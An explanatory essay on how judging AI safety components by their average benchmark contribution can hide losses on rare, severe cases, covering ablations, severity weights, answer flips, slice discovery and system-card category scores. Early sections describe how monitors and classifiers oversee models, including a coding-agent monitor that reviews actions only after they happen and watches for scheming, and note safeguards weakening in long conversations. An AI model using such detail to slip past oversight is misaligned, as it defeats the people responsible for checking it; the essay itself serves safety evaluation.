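# Removing AI safety components by their average benchmark contribution: the effect on protection against rare, severe failures

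## Safety components and why developers remove them

A safety component is any separable part of an AI system, or of its training, that is meant to prevent harm. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, usually run with several at once. Development teams sometimes consider removing one, for example because it costs money or annoys users by blocking harmless questions. A team might run its usual benchmark (a fixed collection of test items, each with a score) with and without the component and find that the mean score barely changes. It then has to decide whether that result is enough evidence to remove the component.

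OpenAI made a similar decision in December 2025. It had earlier announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, a slower kind of model that works through a problem before it answers. Software called a router redirected these conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, OpenAI then removed the router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan. Their questions went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, and distressed users lost the special handling. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified the change with its own test results, in which GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat the reasoning models on most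 safety benchmarks, including those for mental health and emotional reliance.

That may have been a good decision. OpenAI at least looked at tests on the right subject and did not rely on one overall figure. But it changed the router and the answering model at the same time, so the scores compare one model with another and don't show what the router contributed. A good average on a mental-health benchmark also may not hold for the few users in the worst state. That depends on how many such conversations the benchmark contains and how well the model handled them.

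### Monitors, filters and training stages

Most safety components are monitors, filters or training stages, and they act at different points between the start of training and when the user sees the output.

A monitor reads conversations, or the actions of a model that can use tools, and reports apparent problems to people who can respond. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding agents, which can inspect some of the code behind the company's safeguards, according to IT Brief Australia. The monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts a team. It therefore checks actions only after the agent has taken them, though OpenAI hopes a faster version could check them beforehand. In five months it covered tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation reached the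 top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. Measured by catches, the value of that top level is zero so far, but the count would be zero whether the danger did not exist, had not yet appeared, or had gone undetected.

A filter acts earlier and automatically, by stopping something from getting through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built at Anthropic to keep Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its core is a classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. The classifier first checks the user's prompt alone. It then checks the answer as the model writes it, one batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. It judges each batch in light of the conversation so far, because a sentence that looks innocent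 alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. To save computation, a lightweight first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. In the final design, the first check uses the model's internal activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 1 in 2,000. In the rest, the user would have seen the same text with or without the filter.

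Some filters work earlier, on training data. Developers can remove documents from the text used in pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns from a very large body of text before it learns to converse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on open-weight models whose pretraining text was filtered in several stages to remove knowledge related to biological threats. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so a filter on its prompts or answers offers little protection because whoever runs the model can delete it. The models trained on filtered text kept their general performance and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, aimed at undoing the protection.

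The last type of component is a training stage, which shapes what the model itself tends to do. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions that the company trains Claude to refuse requests that involve producing biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, a method in which models learn the company's safety policies directly and reason about what is safe, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Other stages aim to make a model more honest, for example by getting it to admit what it does not know. The effects of such a stage are spread through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, together with everything else the model has learned.

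The same model can serve as more than one of these kinds of component. OpenAI has an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which labels content according to a written policy. In image generation and the video generator Sora 2, it checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*), which makes it a filter. Elsewhere it runs asynchronously, so the user gets an answer without waiting for the check and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). That use is closer to a monitor. A proposal to remove Safety Reasoner would therefore need to specify which product to remove it from, and where in that product.

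### What taking one out involves

A team can switch a monitor off, and later back on, by changing its settings. It loses the alerts the monitor would have raised in between, though it may be able to recover them by running the monitor over saved logs. (Anthropic has required 30-day retention of traffic on its most capable class of models since June 2026, partly to find attacks that stretch over many requests.) Alerts recovered this way come too late to prevent harm that timely ones would have stopped.

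A filter on prompts and answers is nearly as easy to detach, and Anthropic sells the same model with and without some of its filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed requests on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers) to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, released to a small group of vetted users, was the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filter but keep the cybersecurity filter. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again presents one model with two levels of protection. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the handover, and in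 those sessions the two products performed effectively the same. A benchmark made of ordinary sessions would probably show little difference between them, although Anthropic considers the difference large enough to vet every Mythos 5 customer.

Developers can also partly remove a safety component by raising the threshold at which a filter fires or narrowing the range of subjects it covers, which raises the same question about the cases that now get through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced such a change. Fable 5 was released with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. A retrained classifier then cut handovers in biology by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally fire on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, which is more useful than checking whether an overall score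 had held up.

To leave out a training stage, a developer has to train a version of the model without it. Restoring the protection means training again, including any later stages that built on the missing one. A filter on training data belongs in this category too, despite its name. Removing it affects only the next model, which will be trained on the documents the filter would have excluded, and restoring the filter later will not undo that training. A wrong decision about a monitor may therefore weaken protection for a few weeks, while the effects of a wrong decision about pretraining data last as long as anyone uses the model, and a developer that has released the weights openly cannot recall the copies.

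### Measuring what a component contributes

The team in the opening example ran an ablation, which means they removed one component and measured what changed. If every other component stays in place, the test is a leave-one-out ablation. A component's average contribution is the change in the benchmark's mean score when developers remove it, and an ordinary mean weights every test item equally.

In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built guards for a research agent, a system that searches the web and writes reports. The guards cover the user's request, the agent's plan, the sources it finds and the finished report. On a benchmark of 828 queries, the unguarded agent, running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, had a defence success rate of 32.41%. The guard on requests raised that to 45.06%. Adding the guard on plans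 brought it to 48.43%, then the guard on sources to 50.12%, and finally the guard on reports to 53.73%.

A developer looking for a component to remove would notice the guard on sources, which added 1.69 points. But Huang and colleagues added the guards one after another, so each gain depends on which guards were already in place. A leave-one-out test, which would remove only the guard on sources from the full set of four, might well give a different number. Neither number would show which queries had succeeded because of the guard.

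Finding a loss confined to one kind of case requires separate scores for slices of a test set. A slice is a subset of the test cases that share a feature, such as a language, a topic or a conversation length. OpenAI published scores by category for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, and for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a version with further training to label content. On a set of realistic, difficult conversations, the unweighted mean over eleven categories is about 88% safe answers for the first model and 85% for the second. OpenAI describes the two as generally on par, with minor losses in some categories. In the slice for users who express an intent to harm themselves, the scores are 95.0% and 86.4%, while on personal data the second model is ahead. The self-harm gap matters little in practice because OpenAI advises against using the labelling model as a chatbot, but a single mean would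 have hidden it. An older OpenAI test set would have been even less useful for finding such gaps, because recent models score so close to the maximum that the company no longer finds it informative and plans to stop publishing it.

Comparing scores on different subsets of a benchmark does not replace an ablation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those its filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The composite was 22.0%, so roughly 15% of the tasks were diverted. The five-point gap does not isolate the effect of the filters, because the diverted tasks may have been harder. Measuring that effect would require running the diverted tasks again with the filters off.

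Average scores also leave out severity, which is how much harm a failure does compared with an ordinary one. An insulting sentence and a usable recipe for a nerve agent can each count as one failed item. Designers of safeguards seldom treat the two alike. For example, the guards that Huang and colleagues built grade harmful content from 1 to 3. At 1 or 2 the system edits the text and continues, and at 3 it stops.

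Rare-case coverage is the share of cases in which the system's protection works, out of a set of rare, severe cases chosen before the test. If a team collects 40 conversations with users in acute danger and the system responds properly in 36, coverage is 90%. After removing a component, the team tests the same 40 again. Cunningham and colleagues also focused on severe cases when they tested their filter. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions, and none found one that produced all eight answers in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. An average over everyday traffic would have included almost no such attempts.

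### The reasons for removal

Delay is often the first complaint about safety components. Safety Reasoner takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what it examines. The Decoder thought delay was probably a factor in the case of the ChatGPT router, since reasoning models can take several minutes and most users do not want to wait. Computing also costs money, even when nobody notices a delay. In some recent OpenAI launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

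Safeguards also block harmless requests, and to a student with a biology question or a programmer checking a server, the product simply doesn't work. Developers sometimes deliberately accept a high false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that a monitor or filter wrongly flags. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers would still block some benign uses.

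Maintenance gets less attention outside the company. For the biology update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it again. New ways of evading a filter keep appearing, so a filter becomes less effective if nobody maintains it.

All of these drawbacks show up quickly, in bills, complaints and staff time. The benefit of a component that guards against rare disasters may not show up for years, and then only as a disaster that didn't happen. A small average contribution therefore weighs heavily in the decision, because it is often the only measure of the component's benefit. But the same small number can result if the rest of the system already does what the component does, or if the benchmark contains few of the cases the component is meant to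 handle. Here, a component can be removed if coverage of rare cases stays about the same without it, with the most severe cases counting the most. When does a small average contribution show that?

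## How an average conceals a component's effect on rare cases

A small average contribution is good evidence for removing a component if the benchmark weights cases roughly in proportion to their importance, which can be checked with arithmetic.

Divide the benchmark's items into slices, so that each item belongs to exactly one. Let b be a slice's share of the benchmark. Let d be the protection lost in that slice on removal: the share of its items that the full system handles safely, minus the share that the system handles safely without the component. Suppose a slice holds 200 of 1,000 items, so b is 0.2, and safe handling there falls from 90% to 85%, so d is 0.05. Removal then costs 10 items in that slice, which is 1% of the whole benchmark, or b × d. Adding up the slices gives the change in the mean score:

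average contribution = sum over slices of b × d

Cases that make up 0.1% of a benchmark's items can change the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if removing a component eliminates all protection in those cases.

The harm that removal does in real use depends on two other quantities. Let q be the slice's share of real requests and s its severity, counted in ordinary failures, so that s is 1 for an ordinary case. Then:

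expected harm of removal = sum over slices of q × s × d

The result is the extra harm per request. Multiplying it by the number of requests in a year gives the extra harm per year.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, also propose multiplying failure rate, prevalence and severity. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates, which measure only the failure rate. Unlike the sum above, which counts only the failures that removal adds, their formula counts all of a system's failures.

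The sum depends on d being the same in real use as on the benchmark, and on q staying constant. The second assumption is doubtful for a filter against deliberate misuse, because people who learn that the filter has been removed may attempt misuse more often.

### When the two sums agree

If b equals q in every slice and all failures are about equally severe, the expected harm is the average contribution times a constant. Ranking any set of components by either sum then gives the same order. For example, a random sample of real requests would meet these conditions for a filter against mild profanity.

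The order is also the same if each component gives about the same protection in every slice. Its average contribution is then d, and the expected harm is d times a number that doesn't depend on the component. This has to hold for every component in the comparison, and fairly closely where severity is high, because a large s magnifies a small difference in d.

Specialised safety components, such as Cunningham and colleagues' weapons filter, usually don't meet that second condition because they are designed to protect in only a few slices.

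The match between b and q is often poor too. The main safety test sets in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consist of difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models had not handled them ideally, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This selection makes the tests better at finding weaknesses, but it also means that the mean score does not directly measure the harm of removing a component. OpenAI also runs these tests on the model without system-level safeguards, so removing a filter from the product would not change the score, regardless of what the filter had been blocking.

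Yu and colleagues illustrate how widely q can vary with prevalence figures from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and self-harm 0.05%, a ratio of about 119 to 1. On a benchmark with equally many items on each subject, a component that added one point of protection on self-harm would score the same as one that added a point on sexual content. In use, the sexual-content component would prevent about 119 times as many failures. The self-harm component would be worth more only if one failure on self-harm were worse than 119 failures on sexual content, which is arguable but not obvious. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat has sampling biases and that they intend their figures only to show orders of magnitude.

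Adjusting a benchmark average to reflect real use doesn't always favour a component that handles rare cases. The component is worth less when those cases are rarer and more when they are more severe, and the benchmark mean may misrepresent either their frequency or their severity.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 harmful requests, and 10 of them are rare and severe, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. The system has two components. Component A helps only with the ordinary requests, and component C helps only with the rare ones.

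| Component | Slice it affects | Items | Handled safely without it | Handled safely with it | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 9,990 | 97% | 98% | 1.0 points |
| C | Rare and severe | 10 | 10% | 90% | 0.08 points |

With components A and C both in place, the system handles 97.99% of the benchmark safely. Removing A lowers that to 96.99%. Removing C lowers it to 97.91%, which a team that reports one decimal place would see as a fall from 98.0% to 97.9%. Without C, the system handles only one of the ten rare requests safely, down from nine. But A's average contribution is more than twelve times C's, so C looks like the one to remove if the team judges by the average.

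If the benchmark matches real use, so that q equals b, then for every 10,000 harmful requests A prevents 99.9 ordinary failures and C prevents 8 severe ones. C prevents more harm than A if 8 × s is greater than 99.9, which means that one severe failure does more harm than about 12.5 ordinary ones.

That figure is the break-even severity, the value of s at which the two choices result in equal harm. It depends on q. If the rare requests make up 1 in 10,000 of the harmful requests in real use, rather than 1 in 1,000 as on the benchmark, the break-even severity rises to about 125. If they make up 1 in 100, it falls to about 1.2, and C is the better component on almost any view of severity.

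A team can do the same calculation when choosing between keeping C and having no such component. Suppose C wrongly blocks 400 harmless questions for every 8 severe failures it prevents. Leaving aside its running costs, C is worth keeping if one severe failure is worse than 50 wrongly blocked questions.

### Are severity weights arbitrary?

One objection is that s is arbitrary. Nobody can measure how many insults are as harmful as one recipe for a nerve agent, so a developer could choose whatever weight justifies keeping a component they like or removing one they find annoying. An unweighted average at least looks neutral.

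OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which covers combining many measures of a country into a single index, treats all weights as value judgements, including equal ones. An unweighted average makes such a judgement by setting s to 1 for every item. The handbook adds that when an index weights its indicators equally, the groups with the most indicators get the most weight. In the example, the rare slice has a weight of 0.1% because the benchmark's designers wrote ten such requests. If they had written 124 and kept the total at 10,000, C would have had the larger average contribution, with no change in either component.

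This reply shows that equal weights also need justification, but it doesn't show which other weights are right, and published scales differ widely. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of secure programming that gives medium, high and critical cases weights of 1, 2 and 4, and reports an unweighted score beside the weighted one. Yu and colleagues, in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, asked experts to turn four levels of need into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as the lowest nonzero level. The range is far wider for traffic accidents in FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), where the US regulator of trucks and buses values a minor injury, excluding medical and other economic costs, at 0.003 of a death. This makes a death equal to about 333 minor injuries.

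Most safety benchmarks do not distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 they examined did so, and that 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds severity-weighted scoring rare. Even where harm has a monetary value, that value may vary too much for a single figure to be very informative. Yu and colleagues examined 202 awards of statutory damages in US copyright cases and found that the range within two standard deviations, on a logarithmic scale, was roughly $345 to $2.9 million.

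A team that knows the break-even severity only has to decide whether a rare failure is worse than 12.5 ordinary ones, without settling on an exact ratio. On a scale that stops at 4, A is well ahead, since the 8 severe failures C prevents count as 32 ordinary ones, against A's 99.9. At a ratio of 10, A's lead narrows to 99.9 against 80. On the accident scale, C is ahead once the rare failure is comparable to a moderate injury, which counts as nearly 16 minor ones. If the ordinary failures are rude remarks and the rare ones are usable instructions for a nerve agent, a ratio below 12.5 seems very hard to defend. A is probably the one to keep if the rare failures are only unusually rude remarks.

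The choice is harder when the break-even is 125. On the accident scale, a serious injury counts for 35 minor ones and a severe injury for 89, which are both below the break-even, but a critical injury counts for 198, which is above it. When the plausible values of s lie on both sides of the break-even, the team should treat the decision as open and try to get better estimates of both s and q, since q may be easier to measure.

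Some people will reject this exchange and hold that no number of rude remarks is as bad as a mass poisoning. In any weighted sum, a large enough gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. The OECD handbook advises analysts who find that unacceptable to use a method that doesn't allow such offsets. For a safety component, the simplest such method is to set a minimum for rare-case coverage that must be met regardless of gains elsewhere.

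### Gains that cancel losses

In the example, C's average contribution was small because b was small. A component that affects many items can also have an average contribution near zero if removing it improves some outcomes and worsens others. In the formula, d is then positive in some slices and negative in others.

A benchmark might contain 500 harmful requests, which the system should refuse, and 500 harmless ones, which it should answer. If removing a filter lets 20 harmful requests through and unblocks 20 harmless ones, the mean score stays the same even though 40 outcomes have changed. The net harm is zero only if refusing a harmless request is exactly as bad as answering a harmful one.

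Counting flips, the items whose result changes when a component is removed, shows how many losses the average conceals. The fall in the score is the losses minus the gains, and the number of flips is the losses plus the gains, so the losses are half the sum of the fall and the flips. If 10% of items flipped and the score fell by 1 percentage point, 5.5% of items got worse and 4.5% got better.

The best-known evidence that flips can be common while an average barely changes comes from model compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. The study did not remove a safety component, and it tested general knowledge and reasoning. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) summarises the earlier study's finding as 5 to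 13.6% of answers flipping while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

The original paper only roughly supports this. The highest figure, 13.62%, comes from a small Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. That model lost 2.36 points of accuracy, so by the arithmetic above, about 8.0% of its answers went from right to wrong and 5.6% from wrong to right. The figure can also fall below 5%, as the mildest quantization method flipped between 0.3% and 1.4% of MMLU answers.

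Other results in the paper show this more clearly. When Dutta and colleagues reduced the same Llama 2 model to 4 bits, its accuracy on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, stayed the same to two decimal places, yet 6.09% of its answers flipped. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, a model from the company Cohere scored 69.522% both before and after quantization to 8 bits, but 12.4% of its answers flipped.

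Gains and losses are nearly even, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can become right only by changing to one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its two most probable options. Quantization changes the probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap the top two options when the margin is small. Margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers are more likely to change.

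For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. The original model got about 632 of every 1,000 questions right, and 4-bit quantization made about 32 of those answers wrong. It also changed about 49 of the 368 wrong answers, and about 24 of them became right. The score therefore fell by only about 8 questions in 1,000, although about 56 answers had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

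If refusals behave the same way, changing the model will mainly reverse close decisions, where it only just refused or only just answered a request. Those requests can be severe as easily as trivial.

Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning, not as proof that a system has become worse. When they had GPT-4 grade longer conversations out of 10, the largest Llama 2 model dropped from 7.43 to 7.02 when compressed to 4 bits, but the middle-sized one rose from 6.52 to 6.81, a rise they attribute to noise in the grading. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reviews later compression studies that also find changed answers even where scores stay steady. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), however, redrawing the data used to calibrate the compression changed about as many decisions as the compression itself. A team counting flips after a removal should therefore also count them between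 two runs of the unchanged system.

Like the mean, a flip count treats all items alike. In the filter example, 40 flips could include 20 insults let through or 20 weapons recipes, and the team can only tell which by reading the items that got worse.

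## Finding the cases that depend on a component

A team can easily read the items that got worse when there are only 20. When there are thousands, it needs to see which kinds of case they come from, and it can do so by scoring each kind separately.

The team lists features that might matter, such as language or topic, and tags every test item with them. It runs all the items through the full system, then through the same system with only the component removed. For each slice, it calculates d, the protection lost on removal. It sorts the slices by d rather than by their effect on the mean, so a small slice with a large loss ranks near the top. Finally, it reads the items in the top slices whose results changed and judges how severe the new failures are.

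The tagging has to start early, because the information it depends on is hard and sometimes impossible to recover later. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to name the relevant subsets before they collect any data, make each one large enough for a meaningful score, and record the information that identifies it. For example, a chatbot benchmark that stores only the last message of each conversation can't be used to measure how a filter performs in long conversations.

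### Hidden stratification

Tags help only with features that somebody thought to record. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the remaining problem hidden stratification. Data can contain unlabelled subsets, and a model may do much worse on one of them than it does overall. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Serious diseases also tend to be less common than mild ones, so a model may score well overall while doing badly on the patients in most danger.

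They tried three ways of finding such subsets. In schema completion, experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and label the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A model trained to find fractures caught 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle ones. It missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. This method takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal a subclass the experts left off the list.

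In error auditing, a person looks through a model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using a public collection of 112,120 images. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The team measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating images with the condition from those without. The model's AUC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

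About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, so the model could do well partly by recognising the drain. A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the overall score mostly reflected the patients who least needed the model's help.

A subset of cases on which a model performs poorly isn't always important. A model that sorted X-rays of limbs and joints into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

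In their last approach, the researchers used a clustering program to group images that the model represented in similar ways, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so the comparison came close to revealing the drain problem without human guidance. For the limb images, the clusters hardly differed in the subclasses that mattered. The method also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, and ten requests for help with a nerve agent would have been too few to form a cluster of that size.

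### Automatic slice discovery

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, also called Domino, that automates more of the search when the cases are images or recordings of brain activity. It turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. For photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, so a picture and a phrase that describes it have similar embeddings.

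Domino then sorts the cases into groups. It assumes that each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of model predictions, and it adjusts all of these until the groups fit the data well. How well a case fits a group depends on this product:

size of group × match in content × (match in correct label × match in prediction)^γ

The setting γ controls how much weight Domino gives to the model's errors when it groups cases. At zero, it groups them by content alone. As γ rises, it increasingly groups cases on which the model makes the same kind of mistake, such as pictures of empty sky that the model labels as containing a bird.

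Domino describes a group by averaging the group's embeddings and subtracting the average for its most common class, which leaves whatever sets the group apart from that class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the closest match.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a model that did worse on a slice of the data they already knew about. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices of everyday photographs, its top description was the correct name or a synonym 34.7% of the time.

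Domino missed the known slice in nearly two-thirds of the settings. Even the slices described as rare made up between 1% and 10% of their class, which is common compared with most catastrophic requests. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and want them to keep running standard tests on accurately labelled data as well.

Domino looks for cases that one model gets wrong. To look for cases that depend on a component, a team could give Domino the outcomes with and without the component in place of the correct label and the prediction. Items whose outcomes change in the same way when the component is removed would then tend to fall into the same group. Eyuboglu and colleagues did not try this, so how well it would work is unknown.

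More recent work suggests that automatic discovery can at least add to a list of obvious features. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the correct labels from Domino's grouping step so that it could also run on unlabelled data from a system already in use. They first added a hidden artificial hospital tag to chest X-rays, where it tended to appear with disease, and the method found groups whose accuracy matched the effect of the tag. On unaltered chest X-rays, it repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak.

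On skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 images, about 1% of the test set, on which the model's accuracy was only 5%. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. Even if the model got all 17 malignant lesions wrong, it must also have called about 680 of the benign ones malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. Finding the group was useful, but its low accuracy alone doesn't show that the model was missing cancers. A team that finds a group of cases with low accuracy after removing a safety component also has to check whether the errors are false alarms or misses.

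### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy summarises slice scores in one number, the accuracy in the slice the system handles worst. It depends only on that slice, however small, whereas a mean weights each slice by its share of the items. The hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% in the worst group. In the earlier example of components A and C, removing C would cut worst-group accuracy from 90% to 10%, and removing A would leave it at 90%.

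Worst-group accuracy can still miss a large loss. Suppose a system safely handles 70% of harmful requests in Swahili and 95% of those in long conversations, and removing a monitor lowers the second figure to 75%. Worst-group accuracy is 70% before and after. Bissoto and colleagues use the performance gap, the best group's score minus the worst group's, but this gap can narrow because the best group got worse. The largest loss in any slice is more informative about a removal than either measure, provided the team also considers how severe the failures in that slice are.

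### Slices for language models

Language is an obvious feature to start with. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that models are more likely to produce unsafe content, and follow instructions less well, in languages with little training text. Script matters too, because many people in India type their own languages in Latin letters, and models do worse on those messages than on messages in the native script, even when they seem to understand what the user wants. A team that grouped cases by language alone would put both kinds of message together.

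The length of a conversation can matter as much as its subject. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a hotline when they first express suicidal intent, but much later in the conversation give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. For a training stage like this, d depends on conversation length, so a benchmark of single questions would test only short conversations, where the training works best.

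OpenAI has since worked on the problem, and The Decoder reports its claim that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training and a new component, safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to a later one. In tests that imitated high-risk situations within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so it's unclear how many conversations these percentages represent.

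In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. OpenAI ran this test to check that the summaries did no damage, and the result was reassuring. But a team that knew only this result could easily conclude that the summaries do nothing.

Even a test made of long conversations can hide a severe failure if its score averages over all the messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that develop in response to the model's answers. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. If a model sends 50 messages and only the last one violates policy, the conversation still scores 98%. Evaluators could see whether protection weakens by scoring early and late messages separately, or by counting the conversations that contain at least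 one violation.

Tool use needs its own slices because an agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports agentic tests separately from chat and judges the actions the model takes as well as its final response. The card also separates results for images and for users under 18, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps these divisions. For Astra, OpenAI also tested conversations in which no single message reveals harmful intent, with and without safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This comparison is close to an ablation on a chosen slice.

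### Category scores in system cards

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a new model, now often give a score for each kind of harmful content. They compare whole models, but a team could use the same format for an ablation, with one column for the full system and one for the system without the component.

The system card for GPT-5.3 Instant shows how gains and losses can offset each other in an average. The unweighted mean score across its eight categories fell by about 1 point, from 91.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 90.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose by 8.9 points, while the scores for sexual content and graphic violence fell by 6.0 and 7.1 points. OpenAI gives little statistical weight to the fall in graphic violence, but reports regressions for sexual content and self-harm.

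The same card reports that the overall score on the consensus version of HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, fell from 95.8% to 95.3%. The largest weakness was in emergency triage, especially in judging when to ask for more information before referring someone, where the score fell by 10.1%. A mistake there could be fatal, but the overall score doesn't show the larger drop.

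Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compared the next model with GPT-5.3 Instant. The share of safe answers fell by a statistically significant amount in two of the eight categories, from 86.7% to 70.3% on gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content. OpenAI describes the other six as comparable.

These tests use the model alone. ChatGPT has a further safeguard that is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, and it now has more of this content to block than it did with the previous model. OpenAI would need to repeat any measurement of the safeguard's contribution that it made with GPT-5.3 Instant.

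### What slicing can miss

Evaluators can only score the kinds of cases they have thought to test. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it created new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance. In a table published the next month, OpenAI reported that the August version of the default model scored 25.1% on the mental-health set and the October version scored 94.4%. The set consists of difficult conversations, so ordinary users would have seen failures far less often. The August model's lowest score in the eleven categories other than the two new ones was 68.3%, and no one could have learned from those eleven scores how badly it did on mental health.

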